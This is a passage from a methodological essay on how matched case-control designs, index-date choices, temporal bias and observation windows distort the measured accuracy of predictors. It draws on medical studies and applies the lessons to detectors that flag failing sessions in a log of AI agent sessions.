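Simulations by Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, show how much matching can change the measured AUROC. Each simulated cohort had 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had a disease. People with the disease more often had a high level of a three-level trait. Huang sampled cases and an equal number of controls matched on that trait, then computed the AUROC as if the controls were a random sample. In these simulations, the resulting AUROC was 5% to 15% too low. When the correlation between the biomarker and the trait underlying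 the three levels was 0.5, a true AUROC of 0.76 was measured as 0.71.

A useless biomarker, with a true AUROC of 0.50, had a measured AUROC of about 0.43. The matched controls had higher values of the trait, and therefore of the biomarker, than ordinary healthy people, so they tended to score higher than the cases. With 400 cases, a standard test wrongly classified this biomarker as informative in about 90% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%. With 100 cases, it did so in 36%. The error was more frequent in larger samples because they reduced the random variation but not the bias.

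Matching also distorted comparisons between two biomarkers. When both had a true AUROC of 0.76 but one had a correlation of 0.5 with the trait and the other only 0.1, the more correlated one appeared 4 points worse. With 400 cases, that difference was significant by the standard test in about 62% of the simulations. Huang expects correlations to differ less than this in practice, so the errors should usually be smaller. According to the same paper, the bias in the AUROC can be upward in other settings.

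### Two models built on insurance claims

Matching causes a different problem when researchers also train the model on the matched sample, because the model then cannot learn from the matching traits. To measure this effect, researchers rebuilt two published models, for dementia and type 2 diabetes, on Optum, a database of US insurance claims. For each disease, they also trained a model with a cohort design. They tested all four models as a doctor might use them, by scoring patients who did not yet have the disease at a visit in a later period and counting who developed it within three years.

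For the matched dementia model, the target was four controls per patient, with the same age and sex and a visit at about the same time. Only 11,016 of 118,694 eligible patients had enough controls. The cohort model used a random sample of one million adults at their first valid visit, and 4,108 of them developed dementia. The later test covered 12.3 million patients for dementia and 8.9 million for diabetes.

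| | Dementia, matched | Dementia, cohort | Diabetes, matched | Diabetes, cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on held-out data of the same design | 0.657 | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.742 |
| AUROC in the later test | 0.560 | 0.897 | 0.733 | 0.727 |
| Mean predicted risk | 23.95% | 0.70% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Observed risk | 0.84% | 0.84% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The matched dementia model was hardly better than chance. Patients and controls in its training data had the same ages, so it could not learn that age is one of the best predictors of dementia. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the matched and cohort models, because the cohort model also ranked patients better within five-year age groups. Some of the remaining difference may be because the matched model used records from the third year before the index date, while the cohort model used records from the last year.

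The predicted risk of 24% has another cause. About a quarter of the patients in the matched training data had dementia, and the model reproduced that proportion. Shifting the log-odds, as for any case-control sample, could correct the average predicted risk but could not restore the missing effect of age. The model would still give a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same medical history the same risk.

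For diabetes, the matched model did as well as the cohort model. Its controls (about ten per patient) were matched to patients on location and enrolment time but not on age, so the model could still use age. Matching on traits that barely predict risk may therefore have little effect on how well a model ranks people by risk. However, the matched diabetes model's AUROC was 0.10 lower on the later test than on its own test data. Its index date for patients was the day of diagnosis, and one of its predictors was sugar in the urine, which may be a sign of existing diabetes.

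The dementia model's AUROC also fell by about 0.10 between the two tests, so here the matched figure was too high, whereas Fan, Feng and colleagues found that matched estimates of biomarkers' own performance were too low. The later test changed the timing and the mix of patients as well as the matching, so these results don't isolate the effect of matching. They do show that simply adding an amount to a matched AUROC is not a valid correction. Two models are also a small basis for a general conclusion, and because both came from published papers, the design may have worked better for them than it usually does.

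### Reweighting to the full log

A researcher who knows how many harmless sessions of each length the log contains can undo the matching with sampling weights. The 900 long controls represent 99,820 harmless long sessions, so each gets a weight of about 111. The 100 short controls represent 899,980 harmless short sessions, so each gets a weight of about 9,000. With these weights, the rule that flags long sessions produces 99,820 false alarms, which returns its false-positive rate to about 10% and its AUROC to 0.90.

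For a detector that returns a score, the AUROC compares every failure i with every control j:

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ I(xᵢ > xⱼ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ.

Here x is the score, w is the weight, and I is 1 if the failure has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. In Huang's simulations this formula removed nearly all the bias. With 400 cases, as few as 8% of the unweighted 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUROC, compared with about 95% of the weighted ones. Huang recommends computing the weights from the share of records actually sampled at each level of the trait, even when the researcher knows the planned sampling probabilities, because this makes the estimate more precise.

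Weighting requires knowing the matching trait for every record in the log, including the unsampled ones, which can be an obstacle in medicine. The correction that Fan, Feng and colleagues propose also needs data on the matching traits in the population. In an agent log, session length is easy to obtain, but a trait that a reviewer has to judge, such as how risky the task was, may be recorded only for the sampled sessions.

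Even with the right weights, a matched sample can estimate precision poorly. The example detector flags 0.56% of the harmless short sessions, so in 57% of samples it flags none of the 100 short controls, and estimated precision is 3.1%. If it flags one, that control counts as 9,000 false alarms and estimated precision drops to 1.1%, so a sample is unlikely to give the true 1.6%. The weighted number of false alarms has a relative standard error of 67%, compared with 31% for 1,000 controls drawn at random. Matching makes reviewers spend nine tenths of their effort on long sessions, although half of the false alarms are in short ones.

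Matching may be a better choice for estimating how much a new predictor adds to existing ones. In simulations, Bansal and Pepe (2013), *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs*, found that matching made estimates of most measures of improvement more precise, but some less precise. The benefit was smaller with more controls per case. Modelling the new predictor's distribution among the controls seemed to help considerably.

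### Accuracy among similar records

A researcher can also compare failures with non-failures only within groups of similar records, and report the result as within-group accuracy. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, conclude that an analysis of matched data has to adjust for the matching traits, because summaries that ignore them can be biased. They also found that matching is the most efficient way to sample by a trait in many settings, but that it makes a predictor's added value much harder to estimate.

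How to account for the trait depends on what it does. *Accommodating Covariates in ROC Analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2008) distinguishes three situations. If the trait changes the marker's scores among controls, the researcher should adjust for it. If it changes how well the marker separates cases from controls, each level of the trait needs its own ROC curve (the plot of recall against the false-positive rate). If it helps identify cases, the researcher should combine it with the marker and measure the improvement. Session length could do all three in the same log.

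For the first situation, Janes and Pepe proposed the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which they illustrated by adjusting a blood test for prostate cancer for age. To adjust for session length, the researcher calculates, for each failure, the share of harmless sessions of the same length that score at least as high. Suppose a failure in a long session scores 12, and that 1% of all harmless sessions but 8% of the long ones score 12 or more. The failure then counts as caught at false-positive rates of 8% and above. The height of the curve at a false-positive rate t is the proportion of failures whose share is at most t.

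The curve therefore describes a detector with a separate threshold for each session length, set so that every length group has a false-positive rate of t. A team that uses a single threshold for all sessions will not get that performance, and its false alarms will come disproportionately from long sessions.

Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues (2014) offer a simpler measure in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*. For each case, they calculate the share of its matched controls that score lower, counting ties as half, and then average these shares over all cases. The result is the probability that a case scores higher than a control with the same matching traits. It works even when the matching trait is hard to model, such as which doctor's practice the case and its control come from. In an agent log, the equivalent trait could be the customer.

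Brentnall and colleagues show how ignoring the matching can hide a real signal. Women with dense breast tissue have a higher risk of breast cancer, but density falls with age while the risk rises. In a study with 72 cases and 486 controls of similar ages, the median density was 30% among cases over 55 and 55% among controls under 45. Comparing all cases with all controls therefore compares many older cases with younger controls who have denser tissue. This gave an AUROC of 0.54, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value expected by chance. Within age groups, the concordance index was 0.60, and its interval (0.53 to 0.67) excluded chance.

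A lung cancer score based on smoking and four other factors had an AUROC of around 0.7 ignoring the matching, and a matched index of 0.80. The matched index was an average across age groups, with 0.84 for people under 70 and 0.74 for older people, so Brentnall and colleagues reported both figures. The difference matters for screening because the score is meant to select people of different ages.

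The matched index can't replace the AUROC for the full population. An index of 0.5 means that the predictor's ranking adds nothing to the matching traits, and 1 means that it separates failures from non-failures perfectly once those traits are taken into account. For values in between, you can't tell from the index how much a model combining the predictor with the matching traits would improve on the traits alone. In the example log, retried commands have an index of 0.70, but length alone could already have an AUROC of 0.60 or 0.90, and 0.90 would leave far less room for improvement.

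### When a matched comparison is the right one

A matched comparison is appropriate when a team already sorts sessions by length and wants to know whether a detector that is expensive to run would add any information. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but does no better than chance among sessions of equal length, it adds nothing to what the team already learns from length. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compares runs on the same task, which similarly helps show whether a predictor adds information beyond task difficulty.

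Restricting the test can also make sense if the detector will run only on certain sessions. Suppose the team runs the example detector only on long sessions, where it catches 144 of the 180 failures and raises 4,999 false alarms. Its false-positive rate in use is then 5% and its precision is 2.8%. Controls drawn only from long sessions give the right false-positive rate without any correction for length, but the restriction leaves out the 20 failures in short sessions.

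Failures sometimes differ from the other records for reasons that will not hold in future. If reviewers found most of the failures in one customer's logs, a detector might learn to recognise that customer's style of request. Matching on customer removes this misleading clue, and reweighting to the full log would bring it back. Choosing which traits to match on takes judgement, because it is not always clear which differences are accidental. Failures may appear in longer sessions because of how the team collected them, or because agents run for longer when they are stuck and about to do something harmful. In the second case, matching on length removes information that helps predict failure.

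For predictors that score running sessions, incidence density sampling already matches controls to failures on the step reached. This matching is part of defining the prediction task, because the number of steps so far is available when the predictor runs. This does not justify also matching on final length, which is unavailable until the session ends.

### A record as its own control

The closest form of matching takes the control from the same session as the failure. A researcher compares the score of the stretch just before the failure with the scores of earlier stretches of that session. The stretches share the same customer, task and model, along with every other trait that stays constant during the session, including traits that nobody recorded.

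This can be a great advantage for questions about causes. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019) replicated two case-control studies in *A plea to stop using the case-control design in retrospective database studies*. One tested whether isotretinoin, an acne drug, is linked to ulcerative colitis, and the other tested whether a class of diabetes drugs is linked to acute pancreatitis. They also ran each analysis on a large set of other exposures that they believed had no effect on the disease (negative controls), so the odds ratios should have been 1. The replications agreed with the original studies, but the odds ratios for the negative controls were substantially biased. There was far less bias when they compared patients with themselves on the same data.

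Schuemie and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using case-control designs in databases that hold full records for the whole cohort. But their evidence concerns drug effects, and a self-matched design tests whether a predictor's score rises as the failure approaches, rather than whether failing sessions score higher than others.

Suppose a score is always 5 in sessions with a dangerous task and always 1 in the rest. It may identify most of the sessions that will fail, but its self-matched AUROC is 0.50 because it never changes within a session. A predictor that returns the step number has a self-matched AUROC of 1.00, because the stretch before the failure always comes later than the stretches it is compared with. But its AUROC is 0.50 when different sessions are compared at the same step, because they all get the same score.

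The self-matched design also leaves out the 999,800 harmless sessions, so it cannot provide a false-positive rate or precision for the log. It can help a team decide when to interrupt a session they already consider risky, but they still need to check that the score does not just change with time. They can use the step number as a negative control. If a detector separates late from early stretches no better than the step number does, the comparison provides no evidence that the detector picks up signs of the coming failure.

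## At which moment in each record should the predictor be scored?

If a session in the example log fails at step 40, the researcher can score it at step 35, five steps before the failure. A harmless session of 60 steps has no failure to count back from, so the researcher has to invent an index date for it. A simple way to check any rule for choosing index dates is to ask whether someone watching the session live, without knowing how it would end, could have recognised the chosen moment when it came.

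| Rule for the index date | Example in an agent log | Recognisable at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time before the failure | Failures five steps before, controls at a random step | No |
| Matched case's date | Controls at the same step as their matched failure | No, because the failure sets the step |
| Random date | A step between 1 and 50, drawn in advance for every session | Yes, if failures and controls both use it |
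| First qualifying event | The first shell command | Yes |
| Fixed calendar date | Wherever each running session stands at noon on 1 March | Yes |
| Every decision point | Every tenth step | Yes |

Case-control studies mostly use the first two rules, which centre on the date of the outcome, as *Design matters in patient-level prediction* illustrates.

### Counting back from the failure

*The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) lists 19 published studies of sepsis prediction. Nine scored patients at a fixed time before sepsis began, or used a variant of this rule. The rule also requires an onset time for patients who never had sepsis. Some studies drew one at random, and another used the last entry of the hospital stay.

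To find out how much this matters, Lauritsen and colleagues set up the prediction in several ways on the same 19,976 Danish hospital admissions, of which about 6% involved sepsis. In one version, the model scored patients 12 hours before sepsis began, and scored the others by reference to a random onset time. In another, it scored every patient every six hours and had to predict whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours. They trained and tested five algorithms each way, with these AUROCs:

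| Algorithm | Scored 12 hours before onset | Scored every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 |

With six-hourly scores, the order of the algorithms almost reverses. XGBoost hardly changes, but extra trees, which averages many partly random decision trees, drops from first to last, so a hospital that chose its algorithm from the first column would have chosen the one that did worst.

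The dates may not explain the whole difference. Only about one in 750 of the six-hourly records was positive, compared with one in 16 in the other version, and some algorithms perform poorly with so few positives. But the invented dates may also have distorted what the model learned. The version that counted back from onset treated high blood oxygen as a warning of sepsis, which is medically wrong, and Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the design caused this. They conclude that counting back doesn't correspond to a sound clinical question, because it depends on future information.

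Choosing the scoring date by counting back from the failure relies on information that is unavailable in deployment, even if the interval is long. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* scored cancer patients exactly 12 months before their diagnosis and controls 24 months before their last recorded condition. The interval keeps out data from the diagnostic work-up, but a doctor cannot know that a patient is 12 months away from a diagnosis, or that a healthy patient's records will continue for another two years.

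### Temporal bias

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, explain why counting back tends to make predictors look better than they are. They describe the onset of a disease as a trajectory in which people who will become ill start out like the healthy group and gradually diverge from it, with the difference greatest when the disease appears. Measurements that change over time therefore separate cases from controls better as the event approaches. A study that observes all its cases at the event, or a fixed time before it, gives too much weight to one part of the trajectory. The bias does not affect traits that never change, such as a genetic variant.

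Their historical example is Lyme disease, in which a tick bite is followed by a ring-shaped rash and then arthritis. The researchers who described it in the 1970s started from patients with arthritis. They found that the rash predicted arthritis, but they missed the tick bite. A doctor who relied on their findings would have sent home a patient who had just been bitten.

*Clinical care patterns in the 10-years prior to primary total hip replacement* (Menon, Mathew and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharply a patient's record can change shortly before the event. Of the 240,299 people in England it studied who had a hip replaced, 0.03% had a hip injection between 12 and 6 months before surgery, and 15.1% had one in the last six months. A predictor that flags hip injections would catch about one in seven of these patients if scored on the day of surgery, but almost none if scored six months earlier.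 The jump is so abrupt that some of the injections may have been part of the operation or the preparation for it, which would make them useless as a warning.

The bias can be written as a formula. Let Se(d) be the share of failing sessions that a predictor flags d steps before the failure, and let q(d) be the share of its scores on failing sessions that fall at that distance. Then

recall per score = Σ q(d)·Se(d),

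with the sum running over all distances. A test that scores every failure at the distance d₀ measures only Se(d₀). Suppose that sessions fail at step 40 and that the predictor runs at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35, where it flags 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of them. Its recall across these scores is 37.5%, but a test five steps before the failure gives 80%.

The 80% figure would be right for a team that only wanted warnings of failures within the next ten steps, because only the score at step 35 would count. Measuring recall at several distances is also a good way to show how early a predictor works. But recall at one distance doesn't measure how well the predictor performs across all the moments at which it will run.

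Counting back can also make a prediction look more precise in time than it is. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that distinguishes patients six months before a heart attack from healthy controls. If patients' risk is raised throughout the year before a heart attack, the model will also flag people who are ten months away from one, so it hasn't learned to predict that a heart attack will happen in six months.

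### The childbirth experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested their argument on childbirth, whose trajectory is well known. They used US insurance claims for 2015 to match 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December, by age and ZIP code, to 30,000 women who did not give birth that year. They prepared two datasets on the same women. The case-control data contained one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. The cohort data contained everyone's claims from January.

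They compared three pairings of training and test data. Models trained and tested on case-control data had the highest AUROC. When models trained on case-control data were tested on the January data, their AUROC fell sharply, to below that of models trained and tested on the January data. Among the models trained on case-control data, a recurrent neural network, a more powerful method that reads the claims in sequence, beat logistic regression on the artificial case-control test but did worse than logistic regression on the more realistic January data.

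Most of the collapse came from missed births. A woman who gives birth in November is not yet pregnant in January, so her January claims look like anyone else's. The case-control models were trained on mothers only at about six months pregnant, so they learned to predict no birth for a woman without signs of pregnancy. They confidently classified many women who gave birth from October to December as non-mothers. The models trained on January data made appropriately less confident predictions.

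Because the women were the same throughout, this experiment isolates timing better than comparisons of whole study designs do. However, changing the dates also changed the prediction task. The case-control models learned to recognise women three months before a birth, but in the January test they had to find births up to 11 months away. They would presumably have done much better at predicting which women would give birth in April. Yuan and colleagues also chose childbirth as an extreme case, since the evidence appears almost all at once at the start of pregnancy. The experiment shows how temporal bias works, but not how large it usually is.

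### The lipoprotein simulations

Their second example is lipoprotein(a), a blood protein associated with heart attacks. INTERHEART, a large international case-control study, measured it in patients who came to hospital with a heart attack. If the level rises as a heart attack approaches, measuring it on arrival at hospital exaggerates how well the protein would predict a heart attack in advance.

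INTERHEART had no earlier measurements, so Yuan and colleagues simulated them from the published distributions for 4,441 Chinese patients and their controls. For each simulated patient, they drew a level at the time of the heart attack and a lower level for when the patient was still healthy, and connected the two with a curve. They picked a random point on the curve as the measurement and recalculated the association. The table shows the recalculated association as a fraction of the original, for three ways of choosing the healthy level and four shapes of the curve.

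| Healthy starting level | Linear rise | Logistic rise | Logarithmic rise | Sudden rise in the first 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lower value from the controls | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Same percentile among the controls | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 15% below the final level | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

When the level rose gradually, between 17% and 64% of the association remained. Nearly all of it remained only if the level jumped at the very beginning and stayed high until the heart attack, a pattern that Yuan and colleagues say has no basis in biology.

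But the simulations assume that the level rises before a heart attack. If it does, a measurement at a random earlier time must be closer to the controls', and the association must shrink. Yuan and colleagues accept that they can't prove this happened in INTERHEART. As supporting evidence, they cite 7,128 patients from Boston-area hospitals with repeated tests, whose levels had a within-person standard deviation of 12.2 mg/dl around an overall mean of 49.4. Depending on whether they used low or high readings for the heart attack patients, the association ranged from 52% to 137% of its value with randomly chosen readings. But random variation around a stable average would not cause temporal bias. The level would have to rise before a heart attack, and these figures do not show whether it did. The fractions in the table are therefore best read as a sensitivity analysis of what the bias would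 be for a given trajectory.

### Inventing a date for the controls

Giving each control the date of its matched case at least puts both at the same point in time. *Screening history and risk of death from prostate cancer* did this for 330 Finnish men who had died of the disease and five controls for each. Every control received a "pseudo-diagnosis date", the day his matched case was diagnosed, because controls would otherwise have had more time to attend screening. Cases and controls still did not have quite equal opportunities to be screened, because men born in the same year were invited at random times during a calendar year, and a case could have been screened before his controls had been invited. The researchers therefore also counted 178 screenings of controls that took place after the pseudo-diagnosis date but in the same invitation year.

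In an agent log, incidence density sampling pairs each failing session with one that has reached the same step without failing, so the predictor can't improve its score by using session length. But if the researcher always scores the pair five steps before the failure, the test only measures how well the predictor works at that distance.

Menon and colleagues matched dates more coarsely, assigning each control the last day of the year in which its matched case had surgery, because using exact dates for so many people would have taken far more computing. This may do little harm when describing care in six-month periods over ten years. It could do more harm in a test of a predictor, because the controls' dates are about six months later on average and always fall on 31 December. If a case had surgery in January 2020, the control's last six months of data would come from the middle of the pandemic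 and the case's from before it.

Random dates are simpler, but they work properly only if both cases and controls get them. *Statins and Colorectal Cancer Risk* assigned a random date to everyone in a Spanish primary-care database and accepted people as controls if they were under observation on that date. But the cases kept their date of cancer diagnosis, which suited a study of whether a drug affects cancer risk. To test a predictor, the researcher would also score the future cases on their random dates, which turns the study into a cohort.

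A compromise is to draw the controls' dates from the distribution of dates in the other group. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* discusses this method for comparing treated and untreated patients, where the treated must have survived long enough to start treatment. An early evaluation found that the method worked about as well as others, but more recent simulations found that it removed only part of the bias, particularly when events were rare. These studies concern treatment effects, so the remaining bias may differ in size for predictors, but similar distributions of dates don't guarantee comparable records.

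### How record length gives the answer away

Suppose a researcher scores each failing session five steps before the failure and each harmless session at its last step. Harmless sessions usually end with the agent wrapping up, for instance by running final checks and drafting a summary. If 80% of the harmless sessions and none of the failing ones are wrapping up when scored, a rule that flags every session without signs of wrapping up has a recall of 100%, a false-positive rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.90. In live use, hardly any session is wrapping up at step 10, so the rule would flag nearly all of them and have an AUROC of about 0.50.

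The length of record searched also matters if the researcher uses the highest score in each record, because a longer stretch gives the model more chances to produce a high score. A model that returns a random number every 15 minutes would produce 32 scores in eight hours of a case's record and 19 in a control's whole stay of 4.7 hours. The probability that the case has the highest of these 51 scores is 32/51, so this worthless model would have an AUROC of 0.63. Against a control who stays for 30 hours and has 120 scores, its AUROC would be 0.21.

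These durations come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a study of the commercial sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested. It covered 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, with a median length of 6.8 days for patients with sepsis and 4.7 hours for the others. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues first used one score per visit, and the AUROC was 0.86. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for the others, the highest score of the whole visit. They then evaluated the model once an hour, using the highest score of the past two hours to predict sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%.

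Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the first method's choice of scores based on the outcome, which discards false alarms for patients with sepsis more than eight hours before onset. They think the method's recall and false-positive rate are each meaningful, but the AUROC that combines them is not, because the two rates cover different periods.

I would not read the whole drop from 0.86 to 0.62 as bias, 

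because the hourly method also sets a harder task. It compares patients at the same hour of their visit, so the model gets no credit for the fact that most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the two methods in Michigan.

### Controls from another period

Index dates can also reveal the outcome if they tend to fall at different calendar times for failures and non-failures. *Estimating Real World Performance of a Predictive Model* (Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs, 2019) studied a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within a year. One of its designs set the index date by counting back from each patient's death or, for survivors, from the last recorded encounter. Deaths occurred fairly evenly over the four years of data, but survivors tended to keep returning to the same hospital, so their last encounters, and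 therefore their index dates, clustered towards the end. Anything that changed at the hospital over those years could then help a model tell the two groups apart.

In an agent log, this could happen within months. Suppose the 200 failures in the example log are spread evenly over a year, but the researcher takes all the controls from the last month, when all sessions began using a new search tool. The tool was used in all of the controls but only 8% of the failures. A rule that flags sessions without the tool has an AUROC of 0.96, but it will never flag a later session, because they all use the tool.

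The Catalog of Bias entry *Non-contemporaneous control bias* gives some idea of how much controls from another period can distort results, though its figures come from trials of treatments. Across six therapies, 44 of 56 trials with historical controls found the therapy better, but only 10 of 50 with randomised controls did, mainly because the historical controls had worse outcomes. In orthodontics, historical controls made the effects look smaller instead. Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, it is safest to draw controls from the same period as the failures. For agents, that should include the same model version and set of tools.

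### Dates that someone could have recognised

Yuan and colleagues propose three remedies. First, the researcher can score each case at a random time before the event instead of a fixed one. This covers the trajectory evenly only if the longest look-back time plus the observation window is longer than the whole transition from healthy to ill, and researchers often don't know how long that transition takes. Second, the researcher can draw several windows from each case's record and weight them by how common they are. Third, a cohort study can start everyone at a well-defined date, such as a birthday, the beginning of a year or an event. Only the third remedy produces dates that a doctor could recognise at the time. Yuan and colleagues stress that a better algorithm is no remedy, because the data would still lack part of the trajectory.

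Scoring at the first qualifying event suits predictors that respond to a particular situation. *A UK population-based case-control study of blood tests before cancer diagnosis* assembled patients by their first recorded abdominal symptom and followed them for 12 months to see who had cancer. The date of that symptom would make a good index date for a predictor, because the doctor knows about the symptom that day. The study was about blood tests before diagnosis, so it used the diagnosis date as the cases' index date instead.

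The drawback is that records without the event never get a score. In the earlier example, agents used the shell in 55% of the failing sessions. A predictor that runs at the first shell command can therefore catch at most 55% of the failures, and fewer if some happen before that command. A validation should count the remaining failures as missed.

A fixed calendar date works well for patients, who may stay in a database for years. It works less well for agent sessions, because the sessions running at a given moment are disproportionately long. A session that lasts an hour is six times as likely to be running at noon as one that lasts ten minutes.

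For a monitor that runs throughout a session, the natural choice is to score every point at which it could intervene, such as every tenth step or every request to use a tool. Lauritsen and colleagues similarly scored patients whenever staff assessed their vital signs. The best AUROC was 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 from scoring every six hours. Heart rate was never missing at these assessments but was absent from 37% of the six-hourly records.

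Even when the scoring date is a recognisable one, the predictor should use only data available by then. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* examined 12 reports of models meant to run at hospital admission or when the catheter goes in. Ten of them included predictors that change over time, such as how long the catheter stays in, which nobody knows on the first day. Some studies name no date at all, as *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* found for one of the three mortality models it reviewed.

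### Training on anchored data

Counting back from the failure can distort a test, but the evidence is mixed on whether it is equally bad for training. Fan and colleagues, in the study of early-onset gastrointestinal cancer discussed earlier, compared two cohort designs with five nested case-control designs that differed in how they set the index date. They tested each resulting model on a later cohort that represented the intended use.

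For LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops weak predictors, a cohort design gave the best AUPRC in the later cohort, at 0.068. For XGBoost and a simple neural network, a nested design that counted back from the diagnosis did best, with AUPRCs of 0.086 (the highest in the study) and 0.070. Doctors could not have recognised the dates used to train these two models at the time, because the dates depended on a later diagnosis.

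A likely reason is that these dates provide clearer examples. The cohorts contained only a few hundred cases, and many of those patients may still have looked like everyone else on the cohort's index date. Counting back from the diagnosis gives the model a record of each case that probably shows some signs. The model can use those signs if they also appear earlier in a weaker form. In the childbirth data they did not appear earlier, and the model learned to treat their absence as evidence of low risk.

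Major and colleagues found the opposite for their mortality model. Besides the backwards design, they used a forwards one that started from each hospital admission and followed the patient for a year. They trained a random forest on each and tested both on 17,868 admissions from the following year:

| | Backwards from death or last encounter | Forwards from admission |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions selected for development | 23,579 | 92,148 |
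| AUROC in cross-validation | 0.899 | 0.904 |
| AUROC in the following year | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| AUPRC in the following year | 0.416 | 0.565 |

The two designs looked almost equally good in cross-validation on their own development data, and a difference appeared only in the following year. Some of that difference may come from the amount of data rather than the dates, because the backwards design kept one admission per patient and discarded about three quarters of all admissions. Deaths were also far more common, at 8.5% of admissions, than the cancers that Fan and colleagues studied, so there was less to gain from concentrating on the cases.

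The researchers in both studies could tell which design worked because they tested the models on realistic dates. Fan and colleagues found that the nested designs generally looked better on their own development data, so a team that relied on those results would probably have chosen a nested design for LASSO too. Flaws in the test are harder to detect than flaws in the training data, which a sound test reveals, because there is usually no later check.

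If a team chooses which steps to score by counting back from the failure, sampling weights cannot fix the test, because the other steps in the failing sessions had no chance of being selected. The team can build its training set around the failures if that produces a better model, but it needs to test on a separate set of later sessions and use the same rule to choose the scored steps for failures and non-failures.

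## How long should the observation window, the gap and the prediction horizon be?

After choosing an index date that someone could have recognised at the time, the researcher also has to choose how much of the earlier record the predictor uses (the observation window), how soon after the index date failures start to count (the gap), and how long they continue to count (the prediction horizon). Changing any of these lengths can raise or lower the measured accuracy of the same predictor.

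### The observation window

A long window helps only if the records go back far enough, and failures and non-failures often differ in how far back their records go. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained models on the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million Danish patients, of whom 23,985 developed the disease. The median record covered 23 years among all patients but 17 years among those with cancer, probably because their records stop at or soon after diagnosis. A predictor that adds up diagnoses over the whole record could treat a short record as a sign of cancer. Placido and colleagues trained on partial records that ended at many different dates, which should make it harder for a model to use record length in this way.

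A fixed window, such as the last 12 months for everyone, removes most of the difference in how much history each record covers, but some records will still be shorter than the window. If a predictor counts errors over the last 50 steps, a session that has only reached step 20 will tend to have fewer errors, so a rate per step is fairer than a count. The researcher could instead score sessions only from step 50 onwards, but the test would then exclude every failure before step 50.

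This happened on a large scale with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, the commercial model in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. Its developer, the health-software company Epic, advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan and 10% at Emory. The reported recall of 60% applies to the remaining patients. If the excluded cases count as missed, recall is 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

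The length of the window can also determine whether a signal shows up. A Spanish hospital study of heart attack patients and controls measured olive oil consumption over the past year and found a protective effect in the fifth who consumed most. An Italian study that covered two years found none. Yuan and colleagues used diet surveys from the Nurses' Health Study to test whether the window alone could explain the disagreement. They had 3,188 heart attack cases and 94,893 possible controls, whom they matched to the cases by age and sex. They added up each person's olive oil consumption over the one to four years before the heart attack, or before a baseline date for controls, and compared the top fifth with everyone else. They repeated this 200 times for each window. The simulated studies found a protective effect with a one-year window, but only 41% found a statistically significant one with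 two years, and the effect kept shrinking as the window grew.

Yuan and colleagues call the protective effect an artefact of the method. Their simulation shows that the two published studies need not contradict each other, but it doesn't show which window is right. A longer window dilutes a real effect if recent diet matters more than earlier diet, while a one-year window measures a consequence of the disease if people change their diet as they become ill. Someone validating a predictor doesn't have to settle this, but should fix the window before the final test, because reporting the best of several windows overstates accuracy, just as reporting the best of several predictors does.

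### When a failure starts and when someone records it

A gap is meant to exclude two kinds of clue that make prediction too easy. The first is an effect of a failure already under way, such as jaundice caused by an undiagnosed tumour. The second is a sign that someone already suspects the failure, such as a doctor's order for a blood culture to look for an infection. A predictor that relies on either clue is closer to a detector, but the evaluation counts its output as a forecast.

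These clues get into the data because the recorded time of a failure is often later than its onset. Sepsis, for example, has no single agreed starting point. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston area. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours under a definition meant for public-health surveillance, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 5.8 hours under one used for hospital quality reporting. The median warning from the second version of Epic's model was 1.4, 3.4 and 4.5 hours under the same three definitions. The definitions also select different patients, which may explain some of the variation, but a definition that sets onset later makes the same warning look earlier.

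Even Sepsis-3 may put the onset too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would therefore alert them four hours after they would have started treatment, on average.

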